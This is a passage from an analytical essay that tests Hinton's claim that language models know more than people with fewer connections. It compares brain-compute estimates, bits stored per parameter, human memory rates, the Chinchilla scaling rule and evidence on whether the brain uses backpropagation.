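A connection contributes nothing while it is idle, so the number of operations matters as well as the number of connections. Operations are usually counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy on how many FLOP per second would be enough for a computer to do any mental task that a brain can do, given the right software.

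This is different from asking how many operations the brain itself performs. Carlsmith compares it to looking at a steel bridge and working out how many bricks would be enough to do the same job. A better design might need fewer bricks, and the steel bridge is not "equivalent" to any particular number of them.

Carlsmith gave most weight to what the report calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the operations needed to reproduce the signals that brain cells send each other. It goes as follows:

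- The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each receives a spike 0.1 to 1 times per second on average. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second.
- Each signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce. One FLOP is enough to add the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage, and 100 leaves room for complications such as the rise and fall of the current. The total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.
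- Each of about 10¹¹ neurons also has to "decide" whether to fire, which takes 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP per second, depending on how detailed the model is. This comes to 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ as well.

Carlsmith thought that learning would probably fit within the same range. The brain does not have the energy for spike rates much higher than these. According to one study that Carlsmith cites, an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. The count of 100 to 400 trillion synapses would lower the top of the range slightly, which hardly matters in an estimate that spans four orders of magnitude.

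The other methods start elsewhere. The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, at least roughly, and scales up. The limit method begins with the brain's power supply of about 20 watts and the least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit of information. The communication method compares how fast brains and supercomputers move information around. Carlsmith's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), a shorter account of the same work, gives these results:

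| Method | Basis | FLOP per second for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Signals, firing decisions and learning | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Functional, retina | Simple detection of edges and motion | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Functional, retina | Neural networks that predict retinal cells | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Functional, visual cortex | A network that classifies images | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Limit | Energy needed to erase bits | up to 7 × 10²¹ |
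| Communication | Traffic between neurons | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

Some of these estimates are less reliable than others. The visual-cortex figures depend on guesses about how much of the cortex classifies images, which Carlsmith calls "very made-up". The energy limit is not a strict ceiling, because a brain need not erase bits the way a computer does. Overall, Carlsmith judged that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that the task needs more than 10²¹.

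A person who is about 32 years old has lived for 10⁹ seconds. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, matching that person's brain over those years would take 10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations. Many frontier models of 2026 took up to about 10²⁶ operations to train, and most of that year's Claude models took fewer, according to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations has used about 100 times as much computation as the brain, even though the brain has far more connections. Across the whole mechanistic range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, the brain's total runs from 10²² to 10²⁶ operations, so the model could have used between 1 and 10,000 times as much computation.

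The difference is larger per connection. If the brain has 100 trillion synapses, its 10²⁴ operations come to 10¹⁰ per synapse. A model with a trillion parameters, trained with 10²⁶ operations, has had 10¹⁴ per parameter, or 10,000 times as many. So a model could end up with more knowledge per connection because much more computation went into each one, even if its learning algorithm were no better than the brain's.

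After training, the comparison of computing power again favors the brain. A language model uses about two operations per active parameter to produce a token, so Kimi K2, with its 32 billion active parameters, uses about 64 billion. At the pace of ordinary speech, roughly 200 tokens a minute, that is about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second, or one five-thousandth of Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ for the brain.

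### The objection that a synapse is far more than a number

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders argued that estimates like these are much too low. Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI. They considered how soon AI could do nearly all human work at human cost or less, and used the brain as their best guide to how much computation that would take.

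They start from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second and multiply it by about 1,000, because a synapse contains hundreds of proteins, which they think would be unnecessary if it only had to hold a single number, and because Beniaguev and colleagues had needed about 1,000 artificial neurons to imitate one real one. They multiply by another 100 because a neuron also computes when it does not fire. They compare counting only the spikes to measuring the size of a file by counting the 1s in it. The result is 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP per second, and about 10³⁰ operations over thirty years of learning. These figures reverse the result of the lifetime example, since a model trained with 10²⁶ operations has done only a ten-thousandth of the brain's computation.

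The factor of 1,000 now looks too high. Carlsmith had already calculated that the seven-layer network would imply about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second for one cell, and 2 × 10²¹ for 10¹¹ neurons. But most of the brain's neurons are granule cells, and imitating them would not require such a network. Counting only the 16 billion neurons of the cerebral cortex lowers the total to about 3 × 10²⁰. Branch-ELM, with 8,000 parameters, two operations per parameter and 1,000 updates a second, needs about 1.6 × 10⁷ FLOP per second for a cell, or 2.6 × 10¹⁷ for the cortex. That is slightly above the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range.

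Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are right that a decision not to fire takes computation, but Carlsmith's estimate allows for this with a separate budget for firing decisions. The upper end of that budget covers a model that updates each neuron's voltage thousands of times a second, whether or not the neuron fires. The estimate leaves out work at synapses that have not received a spike. If that work affects behaviour, the estimate might be too low by a few orders of magnitude.

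The proteins are weaker evidence. A synapse is made of molecules that constantly wear out, and it has to build, power and repair itself, whereas a memory chip is built in a factory and powered by a power station. Some of the proteins may just keep the synapse's strength steady, which Carlsmith notes is a substantial task.

A more general reply is that a computer has to match only the functions that matter for the task. Locusts have a neuron that helps them jump out of the way of approaching objects. Researchers think its dendrites and cell body use intricate electrical behaviour to carry out a few steps of arithmetic, including a logarithm and a multiplication, which a computer can do directly. Carlsmith makes the related point that a neuron may not be able to do everything that the seven-layer network predicting it can do, just as a hurricane cannot do what the supercomputer that may be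 needed to predict it does. Beniaguev and colleagues suggested testing this directly by teaching a single neuron a task such as recognising handwritten digits.

This reply shows only that the brain's useful computation could be much smaller than its biological detail suggests. Neuroscientists cannot yet reliably measure how a neuron turns its inputs into outputs in a behaving animal, and for most of the cortex they do not know what task a given neuron performs. The cases where simple models work well, such as the locust's escape, may also be the easy ones. Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, offered a more general reason to expect the computation to be modest. Dendrites branch like a tree, so they can make no more separate adjustments than the neuron has inputs. In Carlsmith's example, a neuron with 1,000 inputs takes 1,010 FLOP per update without dendrites and 1,120 with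 ten dendritic branches. It is less certain that the increase stays this small if the branches need updating every millisecond while the synapses need it only when a spike arrives.

The objection is still made. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) hypothesises that human-level AI may need 10¹⁵, 10¹⁸ or even 10²¹ parameters, because the brain has 10¹⁴ synapses and real neurons are complex. But models with about 10¹² parameters already write, translate and program, so at least those abilities do not require a network that large. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accept that AI may need far less computation than a brain, much as aeroplanes have different requirements from birds.

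### What a count of connections can show

Two adjustments to the ratio of synapses to parameters are large enough to matter and definite enough to calculate. Counting each synapse as six parameters raises the range from 20–400 to 120–2,400. Counting each synapse as one parameter, but assuming that only a tenth of the brain's synapses are relevant, lowers the original range to 2–40. The brain has more connections in both cases. The first step of Hinton's argument is therefore sound if it claims only that the largest known language models are smaller than the brain, but the factor of 100 is one of many defensible values.

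The number of connections in a network doesn't measure how much it has learned. GPT-3 had as many parameters before training, when it knew nothing, as it did afterward. Adults know much more than young children but have fewer synapses, because the brain removes many of them as it matures. A smaller count also doesn't mean that a network had fewer resources to learn with, since a model with a hundredth of the brain's connections may have used a hundred times as much computation as the brain.

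## Do models really know more than a person?

Counting bits is one way to test Hinton's claim that models know hundreds or thousands of times more than any one person. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, and picking one item out of *N* equally likely items takes log₂ *N* bits. If a university is equally likely to have opened in any of 500 years, its founding year takes about 9 bits to specify.

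### How much a parameter can store

To measure how much information a model stores, researchers train small models on invented material whose information content they can calculate. Ordinary text works poorly for this because it repeats facts and much of its wording is predictable, so nobody knows how much information it contains.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used a program to generate fictional people. It picked each person's birth date at random from 67,200 dates, birth city from 200 cities, university from 300, major from 100 and employer from 263. These five facts contain 16.04 + 7.64 + 8.23 + 6.64 + 8.04 ≈ 46.6 bits, and the name and pronoun bring the total to about 50 bits per person. The largest collection had 20 million people, or about a billion bits.

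The researchers turned these facts into short English biographies and trained models on them from scratch. They used each model's accuracy to work out the smallest number of bits it must have stored. Models of many shapes and sizes levelled off at about 2 bits per parameter, so a billion bits would take about 500 million parameters. The models could also answer questions about the people, so they had learned facts and not just strings of words.

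Models needed 1,000 exposures to each fact during training to store 2 bits per parameter. With 100 exposures, they stored 1 bit per parameter. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, models stored only a twentieth as much about facts that appeared 100 times. Putting a special marker before the useful text, similar to the site name on a web page, reduced the loss to a factor of two. Mixture-of-experts models with 32 experts stored only 1.3 times less than ordinary models of the same total size, although they used just 8.8% of their parameters at a time. This result supports comparing the brain's synapses with total parameters rather than active ones.

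*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) used random strings instead of facts. Each string had 64 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so every token carried 11 bits. Random strings have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by remembering them. Suppose a model gives the correct next token a probability of one half, where guessing would give it 1 in 2,048. The remaining uncertainty is 1 bit instead of 11, so the model has stored 10 bits about that token. The researchers added up the stored bits and trained models on more and more strings until the total stopped rising.

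The amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with 32 bits of precision instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra bits did not increase how much the models memorised. The researchers treat their result as a lower bound, because training may not find the best settings. The result is higher than Allen-Zhu and Li's figure, probably in part because reciting a string is easier than recognising the same fact in many different sentences.

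These experiments used small models. The ones that memorised random strings had at most 20 million parameters, and a trillion-parameter model has at least 50,000 times as many. Bits per parameter showed no clear trend with size in the range tested, but applying the figure to the largest models is a long extrapolation.

Real training also gives a model far more text than it can store. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size trained on about 7 terabytes of text, roughly 2,000 times as much. In their own experiments with web text, models memorised individual passages until they ran out of room, then began to learn patterns the passages shared. A commercial model must therefore discard most of its training text, and some of what it keeps is grammar and skill rather than facts.

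### What real models have kept

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested how many facts trained models can recall. The benchmark has 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Many ask when a university, museum or bridge opened. Others name a computer scientist and ask for that person's field and one real paper, system, institution or co-author.

Li gave the test to 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, even though models had improved quickly on tests of reasoning. We would expect this if each fact takes up a certain amount of space in a model. Better training can teach a small model to reason, but the model cannot work out a bridge's opening year from other facts.

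Because score rises regularly with size, Li could also estimate the size of closed models from their scores. The estimates were about 4.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 and 3.5 trillion for Claude Fable 5. They are very uncertain. The 90% range for GPT-5.5 is 1.5 to 15.1 trillion, and only two of the models used for calibration had more than a trillion parameters. The method also underestimates the size of models that often decline to answer. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, set lower bounds on size from how much of well-known texts a model has memorised. Neither method independently measures how many bits a closed model stores, since both assume that it remembers about as well as an open model of the same size.

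How well a model recalls something also depends on how often people have written about it. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that model size and the topic's frequency in the training data together predict how well models recall scholarly references. Li found the same for individual facts. Among subjects with Wikipedia articles in at least 16 languages, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47%. Thousands of pages may mention a famous bridge, but few of them give the year it opened.

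### How much a person remembers

In 1986 Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research estimated human memory without counting synapses. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes his method. Landauer collected experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or heard words, music and nonsense syllables. The experimenters tested them minutes to days later, often with multiple-choice questions that even a vague memory could help answer. To remove the effect of good guessing, Landauer compared their scores with those of people who had never seen the material. He then divided the information retained by the study time.

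The rate was close to 2 bits per second for every kind of material. Over a lifetime, that gives somewhat more than 10⁹ bits, or a few hundred megabytes. Merkle thought this estimate was accurate only to within a factor of ten. It may be too high, because people later forget much of what they can still recognise after a few days, and nobody studies all day. But it also leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle, which would raise it.

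Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, reviewed how fast people take in and act on information. A skilled typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, which makes 10 bits per second. Memory contests give similar rates:

- One champion memorised 1,467 random binary digits in five minutes, or 4.9 bits per second.
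- Another memorised the order of a shuffled deck of cards in 12.74 seconds. A deck has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, so this was 226 bits, or 17.7 per second.

These rates count only differences that matter to the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a different key counts as information, but pressing the same key slightly harder does not. The figure of 10 bits per second is also a rate of behaviour, not storage. A person who spent 2 billion seconds, about 63 years, memorising at that rate and forgot nothing would store 2 × 10¹⁰ bits, which is a generous estimate for memory. Some rates in the review are higher, up to 50 bits per second for recognising objects, which would raise the total to 10¹¹ bits.

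### How much a synapse could store

A much larger estimate comes from the synapses themselves. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) asked how precisely the brain sets a synapse's strength. They reconstructed a 6 × 6 × 5 micrometre block of rat hippocampus, a region involved in forming new memories, and looked for places where one neuron's output fibre made two synapses on the same dendrite. Both synapses in such a pair have had the same signals on each side, so experience should have given them the same strength, and any difference between them measures the brain's imprecision.

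The researchers used the volume of the spine head as a proxy for synaptic strength. They had 17 pairs of spines, including some from two other rats, and the two volumes in each pair were nearly identical. Across all the spines in the block, the largest was about 60 times the size of the smallest. That range and precision allow about 26 distinguishable sizes, or log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits per synapse.

Seventeen pairs from one region of the rat brain are weak evidence about the whole human brain. The figure of 4.7 bits also assumes that all 26 sizes are equally common, but small spines greatly outnumber large ones, so a typical synapse carries less. However, a brain can also store information in where it grows synapses, which could raise the total. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity* raises a more basic problem with such totals, which assume an ideal observer who can inspect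 each synapse directly.

 What matters for memory, the same paper argues, is how much a network of neurons can store and then safely retrieve.

### The storage sum

| What is counted | Bits |
|---|---|
| A trillion parameters at 2 to 3.6 bits each | 2 × 10¹² to 3.6 × 10¹² |
| A lifetime of memory at Landauer's rate | about 10⁹ |
| 2 billion seconds of memorising at 10 bits per second | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
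| 100 trillion synapses at 4.7 bits each | 4.7 × 10¹⁴ |

By these estimates, a trillion-parameter model can hold 100 to 3,600 times as much information as a person remembers, a range that happens to cover both "hundreds" and "thousands" of times. But the model can hold only about a hundredth of what the brain's synapses could store if every one were fully used, and an even smaller fraction if the brain has 400 trillion synapses.

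Hinton's argument needs the comparison with what people remember because his second step is about what a person knows. Nobody can show that a person knows anything close to 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits. If people knew that much, the second step would be false, and models would have no extra knowledge to attribute to a better learning algorithm.

The comparison is not quite fair to people, because it sets what a model could hold against what a person has actually learned. Real training data is full of junk, and many facts in it are rare. In Allen-Zhu and Li's worst case, where the model saw each useful fact 100 times and seven-eighths of the data was junk, it stored about 0.05 useful bits per parameter. At that rate a trillion parameters would hold 5 × 10¹⁰ bits, which is 50 times Landauer's figure but only 2.5 times the higher estimate for a person. The model would still hold more than a person, but whether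 it holds "hundreds of times" more depends on how well its developers trained it.

Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that a model with 7 billion parameters could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. They estimated that these sources total 20.5 billion words and believed they contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or less than 0.7 bits per word. Zheng and Meister's figure for English text works out to 5 bits per word. Much of the difference is wording, which a reader doesn't need to remember, but nobody has measured how much.

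### What the human estimates leave out

People remember faces, voices, the way home, how to tie a knot and what happened at their sister's wedding. Landauer's experiments included pictures and music, but they tested memory for particular items, not everything people had learned from years of seeing and hearing. At 2 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model stores 2 trillion bits. A person would match that by retaining 1,000 bits per second over 2 billion seconds, which is 100 times the rate that Zheng and Meister found in behaviour.

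The senses could easily supply that much. Zheng and Meister estimate that the optic nerve can carry up to about 100 million bits per second. Filling all 100 trillion synapses would take only about 235,000 bits per second, so the question is how much of the input the brain keeps.

Zheng and Meister think the brain keeps very little, even unconsciously. Their example is kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual cortex partly rewired itself to match. The edges these kittens saw covered a range of about 40 degrees of orientations instead of the usual 180, and learning this perfectly takes log₂(180/40) ≈ 2 bits. They also doubt reports of photographic memory, since people who had it would win every memory contest.

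The kitten example shows that a large change in the brain may carry little information, especially as a brain has to store the same lesson separately for each part of the visual field. But the range of angles in a room is unusually simple to learn, so the example is little help in estimating how many bits it takes to recognise thousands of faces or control a hand. No experiment has measured how much a person knows in total. Hinton's claim is therefore much better supported for facts that people can put into words than for everything a person knows.

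The number of bits also does not measure the value of information. The order of a shuffled deck takes 226 bits to record and is useless after the next shuffle, while a rule that solves endless problems may take very few. Morris and colleagues similarly count a model's ability to add as generalisation, not memorisation, because the model does not need to have stored the answer to each sum. Models do have such abilities, and they do well in examinations across many fields, but the storage calculation is evidence only about how much they can remember.

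Knowing a subject includes knowing where accounts of it conflict. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tests models, with no way to look anything up, on rarely mentioned facts that may have several verified accounts. An answer counts as complete only if it contains every account and no errors. A model that correctly gives only one of several accounts knows less about the matter than its answer suggests.

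### Errors and confabulation

Models often state falsehoods as fluently as facts. In Li's test, the rate of wrong answers reached 37% to 47% on questions about founding years but was below 1% on questions about capitals. A model that has not stored a year can easily produce a plausible one. The test included many small models, so the best models probably do better than these rates. But on the most obscure questions, even the best models answered only about 22% to 28% correctly, and some of those answers were lucky guesses. Li chose those questions to be hard for leading models, and few people would know any of the answers.

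These errors do not undermine the measurements of storage, because Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the bits needed to explain a model's accuracy. They matter more for what "knowing" means. An earlier version of Li's benchmark deducted points for wrong answers, and every model scored close to zero on the hardest questions because its wrong guesses cancelled out its correct answers. A person who says "I don't know" loses no points under that rule. Some models also decline to answer often, which lowers their score in the current version but makes the answers they give more trustworthy.

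Hinton replies that people make things up too. In a February interview with StarTalk (2026), he said that models' errors should be called confabulations, the psychologists' word for false memories that a person sincerely believes. His example was John Dean, who testified under oath about Oval Office meetings during the Watergate scandal without knowing that tapes existed. The psychologist Ulric Neisser later studied the testimony and found that Dean had the cover-up broadly right, but put people in meetings they had not attended and attributed remarks to the wrong speakers. According to Hinton, brains and models both reconstruct the past from the strengths of their connections instead of keeping a file of each event, so they get some details wrong.

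That is a good reply to anyone who thinks confabulation proves a model has no real memory. It supports the claim that models know more less well, because similar errors can have different causes. Dean had been at many of the meetings and mixed up what he had heard, whereas a model that makes up a founding year may have stored nothing about that year. Hinton conceded part of this when he told StarTalk that "we've created some artificial overconfidence at least", and said current models answer any question like "a not very good expert who occasionally tells fibs".

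## Does knowing more with fewer connections show a better learning algorithm?

One network can know more than another with fewer connections even when both use the same learning algorithm. DeepMind's language model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) introduced Chinchilla, which had a quarter as many parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text. Without being able to look anything up, Chinchilla answered 64.1% of a set of trivia questions correctly and Gopher 57.0%. On examination questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla got 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Both models learned by backpropagation with only small differences in procedure, and Chinchilla knew more mainly because it had been trained on more text.

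Hinton's third step compares models with people in the same way, and the gap in reading is much larger. Millidge (2022), in *The scale of the brain vs machine learning*, calculated that someone who read 250 words a minute for 80 years without sleeping would get through about 10 billion tokens. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion, about 1,500 times as many. A model may also have used 10,000 times as much computation per connection as a brain. With differences that large, greater knowledge per connection is weak evidence that the model's learning algorithm is better.

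### Hinton's later version of the argument

Hinton has since added the difference in experience to the argument. He told StarTalk in February 2026 that a person has about 100 trillion connections but lives for only about 2 billion seconds, whereas a large model has about a trillion connections and gets "thousands of times more experience". In his words, the two are "solving slightly different problems". The model has to fit a great deal of experience into few connections, which backpropagation is very good at. The brain has plenty of connections and has to learn as much as it can from each experience.

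He had made the same point before his change of mind, in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2022). He measured experience in fixations, the brief pauses of the eye on one spot, and estimated that a person makes about 10 billion in a lifetime. He said the brain uses so many synapses because keeping one alive for a lifetime takes less energy than making one fixation, and because gathering experience "involves possibly getting killed". An AI company, by contrast, can collect text cheaply but pays for every active parameter each time the model processes a token.

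Hinton supported the claim about packing with an example from translation. A network with a few billion parameters can translate moderately well between 50 languages. A voxel, the smallest unit in a typical brain scan, covers about 8 cubic millimetres. Hinton assumed that this much human cortex has well over a billion synapses, and he thought it would be very surprising if a brain fitted 50 languages into it. Microscopists have measured 146 to 770 million synapses per cubic millimetre, which gives 1.2 to 6.2 billion per voxel, so his assumption about synapses was about right.

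It probably would be, but nobody has measured how many synapses a translator uses for each language. A brain with 100 trillion synapses also has no need to fit a language into as few as possible, so we cannot tell from the number it uses how well it could compress its knowledge.

In 2022 Hinton took these facts as a sign that the brain uses a different algorithm from backpropagation, suited to a different problem. In 2023 he took the models' greater knowledge as a sign that backpropagation may be the better algorithm. The 2026 version of the argument is closer to the first view, which is more defensible.

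### How much experience per connection?

By Hinton's figures, a person lives for 2 × 10⁹ seconds and has 10¹⁴ synapses, or 50,000 synapses for every second of life. A model with 1,000 times as much experience and a hundredth as many connections would have 100,000 times as much experience per connection.

This calculation treats a second of life and a piece of text as the same kind of thing, and they aren't. Kimi K2's vocabulary has about 160,000 tokens, so specifying one takes at most about 17 bits. In one second a person may hear three or four tokens of speech while also seeing a room, feeling a chair and watching someone react to a remark. The result depends heavily on how much of this we count:

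| Measure of experience | Total | Per connection |
|---|---|---|
| Person, seconds of life | 2 × 10⁹ | 0.00002 |
| Person, eye fixations | 10¹⁰ | 0.0001 |
| Person, tokens from a lifetime of nonstop reading | 10¹⁰ | 0.0001 |
| Person, bits through the optic nerve at full capacity | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 2,000 |
| Kimi K2, training tokens | 1.55 × 10¹³ | 15 |
| Kimi K2, training bits at 17 per token | 2.6 × 10¹⁴ | 250 |

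The model has had 150,000 times as much experience per connection as the person if we count tokens, but only an eighth as much if we count raw bits. The raw figure for vision is far too high, because what the eye sees changes little from one moment to the next and the brain discards most of it. Text is repetitive too, though less so. Counting bits also leaves out differences in quality. Millidge points out that people can seek out the experience they need, whereas a model in pretraining gets whatever text comes next.

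Tokens are probably the fairest unit for Hinton's argument, because his second step is about knowledge that people can put into words, and people get much of that from speech and text. The model learns from vastly more language than a person does. If the argument were about everything a person knows, including how to catch a ball, it would be unclear whether the model or the person had more experience.

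### The rule of 20 tokens per parameter

Hoffmann and colleagues studied how best to divide a fixed amount of training computation between model size and text. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a larger model must be trained on less text to stay within the same compute budget. They trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. In one experiment, they varied model size at each of nine compute budgets. An intermediate size did best at each budget, because the smallest models had too few parameters and the largest had seen too little text. They found that as the budget grew, the best model size and the best amount of text grew at about the same rate. This gives a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. They estimated that a model with a trillion parameters should be trained on 21.2 trillion tokens.

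They also fitted a formula for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found a mistake in this part of the work. The fitting program had stopped too early, and the published numbers implied about 70 tokens per parameter instead of 20. With the mistake corrected, the formula agrees with the rule. For a model with *N* parameters and *D* tokens of training text, it is

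loss = 1.82 + 482 / *N*^0.348 + 2,085 / *D*^0.366

The 1.82 is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The second term is a penalty for too few parameters, and the third is a penalty for too little text. For Gopher the penalties are about 0.05 for size and 0.13 for text. For Chinchilla both are about 0.08, which gives a lower total for roughly the same computation. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the best ratio stays near 20 as computation grows because the two exponents are nearly equal.

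If the rule applied to a brain with 100 trillion synapses, a person would need 2 quadrillion tokens, which would take 200,000 lifetimes to read at Millidge's reading speed. For 10¹⁴ parameters and 10¹⁰ tokens, the formula gives a penalty of 0.007 for size and 0.46 for text, so removing 99% of the synapses would raise the total loss by only about 1%. If that were true of people, natural selection would have had little reason to keep an organ that uses about a fifth of the body's energy.

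The most likely explanation is that the rule describes how to divide a computing budget when doubling the parameters takes as much extra computation as doubling the text, rather than how learning works in general. An animal faces different constraints, so its best ratio is different too. A commenter in the online discussion *Chinchilla scaling already suggests the human brain is too big* similarly objected that the rule can show that someone would prefer more data to more neurons, but not that more neurons are useless. The commenter also doubted that anyone could convert a human life into an amount of training data to within a factor of ten, since there is no principled way to choose how many snapshots per second to count.

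According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), many AI developers deliberately train small models on far more text than the rule recommends, because small models are cheaper to run afterwards. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) mentions ratios of 2,000 tokens per parameter.

The formula is also unreliable when data is scarce. Besiroglu and colleagues found that it fitted five of the original training runs badly, all with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. A person has about 0.0001 tokens per synapse. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models repeatedly on the same small collections of text. According to the formula, a given amount of extra text should lower the loss equally for models of every size, but larger models gained more in their experiments. If that trend continues at much greater sizes,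 a very large network could make good use of each additional piece of experience.

Millidge considered two explanations for the brain's ratio. The brain may have too little data and make up for it with an inefficient number of synapses, or it may learn more from each example and so follow a different law. He thought the second was more likely, though the first might be partly true. One of his reasons was that small mammals and people probably receive similar amounts of sight and sound, yet evolution kept enlarging the parts of the brain that process them. He did not regard this as conclusive. Larger brains may have evolved for other reasons, but the argument fits what is known about brain size better than the 20-token rule does.

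### Learning with more parameters than data

Statisticians traditionally advised using fewer parameters than data points. A model with too many parameters can fit its training examples perfectly by memorising their random details, then do badly on new ones, which is called overfitting. By that standard, a brain with 10,000 synapses per fixation should overfit badly.

A network with two parameters and one training example shows why it can. Its output is *a* times the first input plus *b* times the second. In the example, both inputs are 1 and the correct output is 2. Infinitely many pairs fit perfectly, because *a* and *b* only have to add up to 2. Two such pairs are 1 and 1, and 100 and −98. If the new inputs are 1 and 0.9, the first pair gives a sensible 1.9, but the second gives 11.8. Backpropagation starting from zero finds the first pair, because the slopes for *a* and *b* are always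 equal here, so both rise together until they reach 1.

Hinton told AIhub that it would be "very nice" if researchers really understood why large networks work. He had tested the brain's ratio of 10,000 synapses per fixation on a standard collection of 60,000 handwritten digits. Matching that ratio required about half a billion parameters, and the network still learned to recognise new digits. His explanation was that such a large network soon makes no errors on its training examples, and then stops learning before it picks up their accidental features.

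This result weakens one of Hinton's arguments. He has said that the brain's surplus of connections is a reason to doubt that it uses backpropagation, but his experiment shows that backpropagation can work with such a surplus. He can still argue that some other algorithm might learn more from each example.

Kim and colleagues tested how much more backpropagation could get from a fixed amount of data. They limited the training text to 200 million tokens and allowed unlimited computation. With the usual settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million because it overfitted. They then used up to 30 times the normal amount of weight decay, which shrinks every parameter a little at each step unless training on the data counteracts it. With this change, larger models did better at every size they tried, up to seven parameters per token. Training several models separately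 and averaging their predictions helped further. They estimated that the standard method would need about five times as much text to match the best these methods could achieve.

The models therefore use so much data partly because of how engineers have used backpropagation while text was plentiful. But a factor of five is small compared with the 1,500-fold difference between Kimi K2's training text and what a person could read nonstop in a lifetime.

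### Does the brain use backpropagation?

If the brain also used backpropagation, it would be hard to attribute the models' greater knowledge to a better algorithm. Most neuroscientists doubt that the brain uses backpropagation in the form computers do.

One problem is that backpropagation needs matching weights. In the three-parameter network used earlier to explain backpropagation, the slope for the middle neuron was the output's slope times *c*, the strength of the connection between them. A computer can look up *c*, but a synapse mainly carries signals one way. A brain would need a second connection running backward with the same strength, and would have to keep the two equal as they changed. This is less of a problem than it seems, because a network can learn without matching weights. *Brain-inspired Predictive Coding Improves the Performance of Machine Challenging Tasks* describes how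 Lillicrap and colleagues replaced the backward strengths with fixed random numbers. The forward connections gradually adjust until the random signals push them in useful directions.

Another difficulty is that backpropagation sends signals forward to represent what the network perceives and backward to represent errors. A neuron has one output, so errors sent through it would mix with its ordinary signals.

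Timing is another obstacle to backpropagation in the brain. A computer stores every neuron's activity during the forward pass and uses it in the backward pass, but a brain keeps receiving new input. Hinton told AIhub that this problem was especially serious for video. To learn from a sequence, backpropagation has to work back through earlier moments, which he considered incompatible with processing new images as they arrive.

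In 2020 Timothy Lillicrap, Hinton and three colleagues proposed a partial solution in the review *Backpropagation and the brain*. Feedback connections from higher areas could nudge a neuron's activity toward a value that would have given a better result. The difference between the neuron's activity with and without the nudge would serve as the error signal, which its synapses could use without information from elsewhere. Separate branches of the neuron's dendrites might keep feedback apart from forward signals. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* develops the idea into a model of a cortical circuit that learns continuously, without separate phases.

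These proposals show that neurons might be able to approximate backpropagation. Whether they do is an open question, according to *Evolution of neural activity in circuits bridging sensory and abstract knowledge*. Hinton told AIhub that a body that can turn a stem cell into an eyeball or a tooth could surely build something that does backpropagation, but that he was coming to think the brain probably uses something else. The brain must use more than the simplest form of Hebb's rule, which only strengthens connections. Hinton explained on The Weekly Show with Jon Stewart (2025) that in computer simulations this rule makes all the connections very strong until every neuron fires at once.

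Hinton's third step is strongest if the brain approximates backpropagation badly, because the exact, digital version could then be better. But the brain may instead use a method that learns more from each example than backpropagation does.

### Settling first, then learning

*Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024) proposed such a method, called prospective configuration. In backpropagation, the network's activity changes as a result of changes to its connections, whereas in prospective configuration the activity changes first. The network settles into a pattern of activity that fits both the input and the correct output as well as possible, then adjusts its connections to make that pattern more likely next time.

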